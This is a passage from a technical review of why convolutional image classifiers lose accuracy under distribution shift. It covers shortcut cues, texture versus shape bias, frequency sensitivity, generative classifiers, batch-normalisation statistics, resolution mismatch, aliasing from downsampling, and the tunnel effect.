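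A cue can be more available simply because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images that each contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, with both colours predicting the label. The network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does. In further tests on Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds.

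However, availability is hard to measure on its own. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability increased when the shortcut agreed with the label more often, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. In Waterbirds, a shortcut that the network learned faster than the true label also had higher availability. But the measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another one, as also happened in Waterbirds, where the large majority of land birds acted as a shortcut of its own.

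A cue can also be easy because the rule for using it is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from a cue (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020). If the cue is positive for one class and negative for the other, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in seven bands along the cue's range of values, the boundary needs six pieces.

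Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to predict the label. A GoogLeNet trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But when they trained four convolutional networks on the joined images, all four relied entirely on the digits. Swapping the photographs between images had no effect on the networks' output, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

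The preference for simple cues can lower accuracy even on the training distribution. In another experiment with purely numerical data, one simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while several seven-band cues allowed 100%. Small fully connected networks used only the simple cue and reached about 95% on test data. When Shah and colleagues removed that cue, the same networks learned the others and scored 100%.

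Cues in real photographs are not so clearly separated. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias use semi-synthetic data because features are easier to define there. The ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds must have made some use of the bird, because its worst-group accuracy was 60% and would have been near zero if it had ignored the bird entirely. It was helped by starting from features learned on other photographs. But simplicity bias can also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that it can favour one group over another even in balanced data, if that group's images are less complex to the network.

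### Texture or local shape?

The best-known claim about cues in ordinary photographs is that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture, while people recognise them by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made this claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. They combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 photographs of textures, all of which the four test networks had classified correctly, to make 1,280 pictures covering 16 categories. Their analysis excluded pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category.

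Ten people saw the pictures briefly and chose a category for each, with instructions that mentioned neither shape nor texture. The networks classified the same pictures. The score for shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two counts are the answers that matched the shape category and the texture category. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The other three networks were between 17.2% and 42.9%. Answers that matched neither category don't enter the score, and there were many of these because some pictures were hard to recognise for both people and networks.

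Geirhos and colleagues trace the preference for texture to the training data. They tested a modified ResNet-50 whose features each depend on a patch of only 9×9 pixels, which is too small to contain the shape of most objects. On ImageNet, its five highest-scoring classes included the correct label for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. By this measure, local patterns are enough to label most of ImageNet. They then created Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The small-patch network's score on this set was only 10.0%. A standard ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, so convolution does not force a network to prefer texture.

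*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the experiment. First, the "textures" also contain colours and fragments of outlines, so a network that picks the texture category may be responding to those. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture category covers more of the picture. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each object, which may have steered them towards shape.

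There is some evidence for the second objection. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker. Hermann and colleagues also cite a study in which networks chose shape more often as the background texture faded. The third objection has less support. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore shape and pick the texture category, the people still showed a substantial shape bias. If they used the same icons, though, this control doesn't rule out an effect of the icons.

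Burgert and colleagues propose a different test, in which they weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They took 50 photographs for each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. Cutting the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape. A 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupts local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduces texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took part, this time choosing from a list of category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

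| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. Architecture alone doesn't explain this reliance, because the same network kept 62% with local shape disrupted after a modern training recipe with stronger regularisation, more varied image alterations and a longer schedule. EfficientNet kept only 24%, even though it was also trained with a modern recipe.

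The 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable, because the two alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture, while 6×6 shuffling leaves about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. Comparing people and networks on the same alteration is safer. With reduced texture, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so the network depends on texture more than people do, even though it depends on local shape still more.

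Two features of the design may also affect the comparison. Most of the photographs were those a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, so they may not represent ordinary pictures. The modern recipe may have trained networks on similar damage, since some training methods cut pieces out of images.

The two experiments can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a network adds up evidence, and in a normal photograph of a cat the texture contributes 3 points to "cat" and the shape contributes 2. If the cat is given elephant skin, the network has 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so it classifies the image as an elephant. If the texture is removed, the network still classifies the image as a cat, because "cat" has 2 points and no other class has any. The first experiment would therefore show a complete preference for texture, even though the second would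 show no loss of accuracy when texture is missing.

Part of the remaining dispute is over what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues use the word for any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture full of bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues use it for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the outlines of parts as shape. A row of bottle necks could be texture under the first definition and local shape under the second. Both experiments indicate that a standard ResNet-50 depends on small-scale structure more than people do, and that training can change this. Neither shows how much of that dependence is on surface patterns alone.

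The cues that networks rely on also vary with the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial pictures, reducing texture substantially lowered performance. On most of the medical datasets, removing colour had that effect. It is therefore too general to say that convolutional networks are biased towards texture, or to say the opposite.

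### Fine detail, noise and blur

Surface patterns and small contours are both fine detail, so researchers can study a network's reliance on fine detail without determining which of the two it uses. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Slowly varying waves, called low spatial frequencies, form the broad areas of light and dark, while rapidly varying waves, called high spatial frequencies, form fine detail and sharpen edges.

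Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with either the low or the high frequencies removed. With only high frequencies left, the pictures looked almost blank to people, but a network could still label more than 50% of them correctly. With only low frequencies left, they looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was above 30%. High frequencies carry a lot of information about the labels, so training can lead a network to use them.

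Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies affect a trained network by adding one wave at a time to the test images, always with the same total strength, and recording the error rate. A normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on images with added random noise made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones.

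Training with noise improves accuracy on noisy images and on many blurred ones, but lowers it on images with fog or reduced contrast. Noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones, which helps explain this trade-off. Like training with noise, adversarial training, which uses small perturbations chosen to cause errors, makes networks rely more on low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy under the strongest contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%.

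A network that relies on low frequencies should cope with both noise and blur. The two can affect a network that relies on high frequencies differently, because noise adds false detail while blur removes real detail. For example, suppose the brightness in a row of pixels jumps from 0 to 10, and a filter responds when neighbouring pixels differ by more than 5. Random noise of up to 2 in either direction changes any difference by at most 4, so the filter still responds to the jump and not to the flat areas. Blurring the row by replacing each pixel with the average of the five pixels centred on it turns the jump into a slope with steps of 2, and the filter no longer responds. A filter for faint patterns, with differences of 1 or 2, would have trouble in both cases.

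The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet shows this split. The figures are Corruption Errors, the measure defined earlier on which AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Zoom blur | Mean of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71.2 | 88.8 | 90.9 | 77.3 |

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. Because the two means are almost equal, they don't show that each network has a different weakness. Training on both sets of images together lowered the mean to 69.3. It is unclear whether greater use of shape causes such gains, since Burgert and colleagues cite work suggesting that stylised training may improve robustness independently of shape bias.

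Frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise whose strength at each frequency matched that of fog. Its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinarily trained network, though it should have improved if only frequency mattered. Fog reduces contrast in a structured way across the picture, and random noise with the same frequencies does not reproduce that.

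Later studies found that reliance on particular frequencies varies between networks and can help or hurt accuracy. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) reports that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) searched for the frequencies that ImageNet networks use to recognise particular classes. Networks that relied on these frequency shortcuts performed well on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C, where most of the texture survives, but the shortcuts reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R, whose drawings and sculptures have different textures. A benchmark made only of texture-preserving images could therefore overstate the robustness of networks that use frequency shortcuts.

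### Does the training objective cause shortcuts?

Most image classifiers are discriminative, which means that training fits the probability of the label given the image, p(y|x). Geirhos and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on shortcuts, put part of the blame on this objective, because any cue that separates the classes in the training data is enough to satisfy it. A generative classifier instead learns p(x|y), the probability of the whole image given the label, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the class:

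$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\; p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

To model pictures of water birds well, a generative classifier has to account for the bird as well as the water. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether this makes such classifiers rely less on shortcuts.

For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from a picture. To classify a picture, the method adds noise to it and has the model predict that noise once for each possible label. It repeats this with many samples of noise and picks the label with the smallest average prediction error. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation this takes impractically high.

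They trained both kinds of classifier from scratch. The discriminative ones for images were ResNets trained in the ordinary way. The first pair of columns in the table gives accuracy on the training distribution, and the second gives accuracy in the worst group or, for Camelyon17, in a new hospital:

| Dataset | Ordinary test: discriminative | Ordinary test: generative | Shifted or worst group: discriminative | Shifted or worst group: generative |
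|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (faces, blond or not) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |

The 32.2% on Waterbirds is well below the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured, mainly because their network started from pretrained weights.

The two models behind the 47-point gap on Waterbirds differed in architecture and size as well as training objective. The diffusion model has 395 million weights, and ResNet-50 has 26 million. A larger ResNet would probably not have closed the gap, since Li and colleagues found no improvement with ResNets of up to 152 layers. They did not run the more direct check of training the diffusion model's architecture as a discriminative classifier. The generative classifier also had higher ordinary accuracy on Waterbirds, and its results fall on the same trend line as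 those of the discriminative networks, so its gain there could come from better learning in general rather than special resistance to shortcuts. The CelebA result is better evidence of such resistance, because worst-group accuracy rose by 19 points while ordinary accuracy fell slightly.

Li and colleagues did match the architecture and size in a text experiment on detecting toxic comments. Changing only the objective, from discriminative to generative, raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. On the same dataset, they measured how strongly each training example pushed on the weights. The push from majority examples soon faded almost to nothing in the discriminative model, as the derivative given earlier would suggest, but persisted throughout training in the generative model. This supports the idea that the objective contributes to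 shortcuts, although the matched comparison involved no convolutional network.

They also studied a simpler case in which the effect of the data is easier to see. The core cue is a number that averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with standard deviation σ. The shortcut has the value +B or −B and matches the class 90% of the time. Their generative method here is linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class. When the cues are independent within each class, it gives each cue a weight equal to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance:

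$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{2}{\sigma^2},\qquad w_{\text{shortcut}}=\frac{1.6B}{0.36B^2}=\frac{4.44}{B}$$

With σ = 0.15, an average value of the core cue contributes 88.9 to the decision and the shortcut contributes 4.4, so the classifier almost never misclassifies an example because its shortcut disagrees with the core cue. In the experiments, this method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, needed thousands.

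With σ = 0.6, the core cue contributes only 5.6 on average, and the generative classifier would get only about 63% of the mismatched examples right even with unlimited data. In Li and colleagues' simulations with this value, it did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and mismatched examples. Training with a generative objective gives more weight to cues that vary little within a class, so it protects against a shortcut only if the intended cue varies less than the shortcut does. Birds of the same kind can differ a good deal in pose, size and plumage, and the water behind them may vary less.

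## How do normalisation, image size and downsampling add to the loss?

Accuracy can fall even when the useful cues are still in the image and still match the label, because some parts of a convolutional network and its image preprocessing only suit data like the training set. Batch normalisation is the best-studied example.

### Stored statistics on shifted images

After training, batch normalisation uses stored statistics. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 1, with a learned scale of 1 and offset of 0, so that each value x becomes (x − 2)/1. On images like those in the training set, the output averages 0. If the values follow a bell curve, ReLU sets half of them to zero, and the average after ReLU is 0.4. If a new camera raises the channel's mean to 5, the output averages (5 − 2)/1 = 3 and ReLU sets almost none of the values to zero. The next layer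 then receives values that average 3.0 instead of 0.4, which its weights were not trained to handle.

The error can grow or shrink as it moves through the network. If a filter in the next layer has weights on this channel that add up to 2, its average response rises by 5.2, but if they add up to 0.2, the rise is only 0.5. The next normalisation layer doesn't remove the rise, because the stored mean it subtracts is also out of date.

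In *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) measured how estimation shift changes with depth. Estimation shift is the difference between a batch normalisation layer's stored statistics and the actual statistics of its inputs on the test images. They trained a 20-layer fully connected network on 32 to 1,024 handwritten digits drawn from a set of 10,000, and tested it on the whole set. Estimation shift tended to be larger in deeper layers, and was larger overall with fewer training images. With 32 training images, the test error was 73.0% with batch normalisation and 57.7% without it.

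They then replaced batch normalisation in every other layer with group normalisation, which computes a mean and variance from each image separately and stores neither. The mismatch in the remaining layers shrank and no longer grew with depth.

The shift in this experiment came from having very few training images, which is different from moving to a new hospital or camera. Huang and colleagues tested ResNet-50, which is closer to the networks discussed so far. They added random errors to the stored statistics in its early blocks, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell significantly, so wrong statistics can lower accuracy even when the images haven't changed. A version with group normalisation in part of each block was more stable.

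Batch normalisation may behave differently after training for reasons other than incorrect statistics. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) found that networks trained on very small batches can use the batch statistics to pass information between distant parts of an image. Switching to stored values prevents this, which would lower accuracy even if the stored values were correct.

### Recomputing the statistics

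Replacing the stored normalisation statistics with ones computed from shifted images tests whether the mismatch between the two lowers accuracy. This requires no labels and leaves the weights unchanged. If accuracy recovers, the mismatch caused that part of the loss, and the network's filters must still be extracting useful information from the shifted images.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recomputed ResNet-50's batch-normalisation statistics on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet pictures. They did this separately for each corruption and severity, using all 50,000 corrupted images. The network's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and its mean Corruption Error fell from 76.7 to 62.2. Recomputing the statistics also helped all 25 standard pretrained networks they tried.

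They conclude that changes in the means and variances of features can explain most of the loss on corrupted images, but the ResNet-50 results don't support "most". The network labels 76.1% of clean images correctly. Corruption lowered its accuracy by about 37 points, and the new statistics restored 11.5 of those, a little under a third. Some of the remaining loss may come from changes that a mean and a variance can't describe. Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf (2021) point out in *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that normalisation can undo a shift or a rescaling of the activations but not a change in the shape of their distribution.

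The repair doesn't need thousands of images. With only a few, the new estimates are noisy, so Schneider and colleagues mixed them with the stored ones:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here μ_s is the stored mean, μ_t is the mean over n new images, and N sets how much weight the stored mean gets. For the channel with a stored mean of 2 and a new mean of 5, the combined mean is 3 when N = 16 and n = 8. With eight images at a time, ResNet-50 reached 48.6%, and even a single image brought some improvement.

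However, the repair depends on the images in a batch having shifted in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, it lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) warns that the usual repair can even be counter-productive when a batch mixes images from several sources. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) calls it unrealistic to rely on a certain batch size once a network is in use. A camera that films in fog all morning meets these conditions better than a website that receives unrelated photographs one by one.

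The mismatch also depends on the training data. Schneider and colleagues tested a large convolutional network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. New normalisation statistics barely changed its mean Corruption Error, from 51.7 to 51.6, but lowered the error of the same design trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7.

### When the repair lowers accuracy

*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) reports shifts for which the stored statistics work better than new ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The ImageNet rows are for a ResNet-50, and the CIFAR-10 rows are for a WideResNet, a ResNet with more filters per layer.

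| Test images | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10, black border | 65.0 | 52.5 |

They explain these results by showing that the repair exactly undoes a shift that changes every value x in a channel to ax + b, with the same a and b for every image and position. A uniform loss of contrast can come close to such a shift. The repair can do harm when images, or parts of an image, change in different ways.

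Recomputing the normalisation mean on new data can lower accuracy when class frequencies change. Suppose a feature averages −2 in one class and +2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If the classes are equally common and the classifier's boundary is at 0, it gets 97.7% of images right. If the first class then grows to seven eighths of the images, accuracy stays at 97.7% because the features of each class haven't changed, but the overall mean falls from 0 to −1.5. Restoring the mean to 0 adds 1.5 to every value, which moves the larger class's average from −2 to −0.5. Nearly a third of that class now falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and overall accuracy drops to about 73%.

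Burns and Steinhardt saw the same effect on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. When they recomputed the statistics on images from a single class, accuracy fell below 50%. It stayed high when they kept the original statistics in the last 16 of the 37 normalisation layers, probably because early layers respond to edges and colours that most classes share, while later ones respond to patterns specific to a class.

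The black border is a shift that affects only some positions. It covered three quarters of each picture and left the object in the centre untouched. Batch normalisation computes one mean per channel over all positions, so the border dominated the new mean and the repair distorted the object's features.

The loss on ImageNet-V2 came instead from a difference in cropping. The stored statistics came from randomly cropped training images, while the new ones came from test images without random crops. When Burns and Steinhardt applied the training crops while recomputing, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose to 63.8%, slightly above the original 63.2%. The loss is therefore poor evidence that the repair misaligns classes on ImageNet-V2, but it does show that the repair can lower accuracy by correcting for a harmless difference in image preparation.

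Recomputing the normalisation statistics on the new images works best for changes in style and local detail. If every picture becomes greener, for example, a filter that responds to green and raises the score for "frog" will respond too strongly everywhere, and subtracting the new mean corrects it. New poses and surroundings don't change a channel as uniformly. On ObjectNet, Schneider and colleagues gained only about two points from new statistics, and on ImageNet-A the error stayed above 99%. They infer that the main problem there is which features the network learned to use.

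### Networks without batch normalisation

Group normalisation and the related layer normalisation normalise each image separately, in the same way during and after training. They have no stored statistics to go out of date, but a network that uses them can still lose accuracy under distribution shift.

Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. Its mean Corruption Error was 72.4, lower than the batch-normalised network's 76.7 but well above its 62.2 with new statistics. They argue that corruption still changes the activations of group-normalised networks, in a form that is harder to correct. But the group-normalised network was more accurate than the batch-normalised one with new statistics, both on ObjectNet (29.2% against 24.0%) and on the shuffled corruptions (42.7% against 39.1%). Group normalisation therefore seems to be the better choice when the type of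 shift varies from image to image.

*Adapting Without Gradients* (Khazem and Mohamed Serouis, 2026) found a larger difference when it tested six networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Two ResNets with batch normalisation averaged 72.0% accuracy, while four networks with layer normalisation averaged 86.7%. The ResNets rose to 85.7% after Tent, a method that recomputes the normalisation statistics and also adjusts the learned scales and offsets. This suggests that mismatched statistics caused most of the gap. But three of the four layer-normalised networks are transformers and the fourth is a ConvNeXt, so the two groups also differed in architecture.

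Burns and Steinhardt made a more controlled comparison, using the same architecture and training settings. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the batch-normalised version did much worse than the group-normalised one before the repair but better after it. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) also compared matched networks, using small images of digits and clothing. The networks with batch normalisation often remained accurate under weak noise but lost accuracy more abruptly than the others as the noise grew.

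Two other recent results are harder to interpret. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) found that replacing a test image with one randomly altered copy reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy by up to 43% on a set of tissue images. The paper attributes the loss to batch normalisation's stored statistics, which were computed from unaltered images. But the models that lost less had no convolutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalisation. In *Measuring Robustness of Speech Recognition from MEG Signals Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a convolutional network that reads brain signals improved from 47.5% to 61.0% on shifted data when the researchers added a layer that normalises each example separately. This supports per-example normalisation, but the study didn't test it on images.

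Removing normalisation altogether can be worse than keeping it. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) trained ResNet-18s on data that contained a shortcut. Their accuracy on clean images was 78.1% with batch normalisation and 69.8% with no normalisation.

Much of the loss can also remain without batch normalisation. The original ConvNeXts use layer normalisation, yet they scored far lower on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that adapting networks to new data by updating them on unlabelled test images was more stable with group or layer normalisation than with batch normalisation. Even then, adaptation could still fail so badly that the network gave every image the same label.

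### Object size in training and test images

The random crops that complicated the repair on ImageNet-V2 also change how large objects appear. During training, the usual procedure cuts a random rectangle from each photograph and resizes it to 224×224 pixels. At test time, it resizes the whole photograph so that the shorter side has 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224×224 pixels.

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) calculated that with standard settings an object in a test image is on average about 0.80 times as large as in training. For example, if a dog is 200 pixels wide in a 500×500-pixel photograph, a training crop that covers half the area has sides of 354 pixels, and resizing it to 224 pixels makes the dog 200 × 224/354 = 127 pixels wide. For testing, the whole photograph is resized to 256 pixels, which makes the dog 200 × 256/500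 = 102 pixels wide. Convolution has no built-in way to handle this difference, because a filter that fits a dog's ear at one size doesn't fit it at another.

Larger test images should therefore raise accuracy, and they do up to a point. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% on test images of that size, 78.4% at 288 and 76.6% at 448. It scored only 65.4% at 128 pixels and 29.4% at 64, although images that small also contain less detail.

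Changing the image size also changes the output of global average pooling, which replaces each final map with its mean. At 224 pixels these maps are 7×7, so each mean covers 49 values. At 64 pixels they are 2×2, and a mean of only four values varies more. Touvron and colleagues found that going from 224 to 64 pixels raised the share of pooled features equal to zero from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 from 1.2% to 11.9%. At 448 pixels the features became less spread out. In both cases, the final classifier receives values in a different range from those it was trained on.

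They corrected this by retraining only the final classifier and the last batch normalisation layer on the original training photographs at the larger size. Accuracy rose to 79.0% at 384 pixels. Retraining the classifier alone gave 78.9%, so retraining the normalisation layer added very little. A follow-up, *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2020), applied the method to EfficientNets, and the improvement also held on ImageNet-V2.

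The two-point gain on ordinary images is small compared with the losses on ImageNet-C or ObjectNet, but it shows that standard image preparation can create a small shift that already affects an ordinary test score. Photographs taken from farther away could cause larger differences in object size.

### Small translations

Moving an object slightly within the picture should not change its label, but downsampling, which shrinks a network's feature maps by discarding some of the results, can make the prediction change. Without downsampling, if the image moves by one pixel, the feature maps move with it, and their means after global average pooling stay the same apart from effects at the border.

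*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. With windows of two, max pooling turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one position, each window contains one 0 and one 1, so the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. The average output doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the input pattern is the same. Strided convolutions, such as those in the 20-layer ResNet described at the beginning, have the same problem.

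Downsampling can cause aliasing. The sampling theorem requires samples at least twice as frequent as the fastest variation in a signal, and a network breaks this rule when it keeps only every second value of a feature map with sharp peaks. Repeated downsampling makes the problem worse. The 20-layer ResNet halves its maps twice, so the argument that its features stay unchanged when an image shifts is exact only for shifts by multiples of four pixels in each direction, or one in 16 possible shifts. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) puts the figure at one in 3,600 for InceptionResNetV2, a much deeper network.

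Azulay and Weiss moved 1,000 ImageNet test images by one pixel and counted how often the predicted class changed. When they shifted an ordinary crop, the prediction changed for 6% of images with one version of ResNet-50 and 14% with another. When they shrank the image and placed it on a black background before moving it, the figures were 20% and 29%. Two different predictions for the same object can't both be right, so if 20% of predictions change, average accuracy over the two positions can be at most 90%.

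The small picture on a black background is itself shifted data. This matters because random crops in training can teach a network to ignore small movements, but mostly in pictures like the training ones. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test image was by comparing it with its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using ResNet-50's penultimate-layer features. Small movements almost never changed predictions for the most typical images, but the chance of a change approached 30% for the least typical ones, even with ordinary crops. Distribution shift can therefore bring back a sensitivity to position that tests on ordinary images can miss.

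Zhang's remedy blurs each map slightly before discarding values. In the one-dimensional example, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which have the same average. He tested this on CIFAR-10 with a VGG network trained without randomly shifted images. The standard version scored 91.6% on the original test images and 87.4% after random shifts. With the strongest blur, both scores were 93.0%. Training the standard version on shifted images also removed the loss from shifting.

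On ImageNet-C, blurring reduced ResNet-50's average error from 60.6% to 58.1%. Part of this gain is a general improvement, since blurring also raised accuracy on clean images by almost a point. The 2.5-point gain is much smaller than the 11.5 points that Schneider and colleagues recovered by recomputing the normalisation statistics.

Blurring doesn't fully solve the problem, because later steps can make the feature maps sharp again. Azulay and Weiss give an example in which a single peak, blurred and then sampled at every second position, becomes 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on the peak's position. Both add up to 8, but if the next step keeps only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. In their tests, networks with blurring still changed their predictions for about 15% of small images on a black background when the image moved by one pixel.

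A network that never downsamples avoids aliasing. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10, and its predictions did not depend on position. Its accuracy, about 80%, was similar to that of a version with downsampling. For larger images, however, this approach requires too much computation. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) instead uses the network's responses to choose which values to keep when downsampling, so that the choice moves with the image. The resulting networks gave the same prediction at every position in 100% of cases, with no loss of accuracy. A network can also give the same wrong label at every position, so this consistency does not guarantee accuracy on shifted data.

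## At what depth in the network is generalisation lost?

A network can separate its training classes well and still give different unseen classes nearly the same features. Researchers have fitted linear probes to successive layers to find the depth at which the differences between such classes are lost. Most of them used classes the network had never seen, so their results may not apply to shifted images of familiar classes.

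### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained several networks on small photographs and fitted a probe to every layer. They trained one of these, a 19-layer network without residual connections called VGG-19, on CIFAR-10. A probe on its seventh layer reached 98% of the network's final accuracy, so the last twelve layers added very little accuracy.

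They then froze the network and fitted new probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection whose 100 classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's. Accuracy on these unseen classes was highest around the seventh layer and fell in later layers.

According to the tunnel-effect hypothesis, which generalises this result, a sufficiently large network splits into two parts during training. The early layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The later layers, called the tunnel, compress the representation, which lowers probe accuracy on other data but not on the original classes.

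Resetting the tunnel's weights to their starting values significantly lowered a trained network's accuracy, so the network still depends on its tunnel. But a network doesn't need most of these layers if it is trained without them. VGGs trained from scratch with fewer layers were about as accurate as VGG-19, provided they had at least as many layers as its extractor. In fully connected networks, adding depth lengthened only the tunnel.

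The split is less sharp in ResNets. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, probes reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 20 but 98% only at layer 29, so where the tunnel starts depends on the threshold. It also depends on the number of classes. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, probes on the same architecture reached 95% at layer 29.

### How compression could discard useful features

Masarczyk and colleagues measured compression by numerical rank, which counts the directions in which a layer's outputs vary appreciably. They computed the covariance matrix of the outputs over many images. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, give the amount of variation along a set of perpendicular directions. The numerical rank is the number of values above a thousandth of the largest:

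$$\text{rank}=\#\{\,i:\ \sigma_i>0.001\,\sigma_1\}$$

If the values were 100, 20, 0.5 and 0.05, the threshold would be 0.1, and the rank would be 3 because three values exceed that threshold. In VGG-19, the rank fell across the tunnel's layers to about ten, the number of classes. Images of the same class moved closer together, while the centres of the classes moved apart. This drop in rank appeared within the first 75 training steps. ResNet-34 had higher ranks, with a spike at layer 29, so its compression did not increase steadily with depth.

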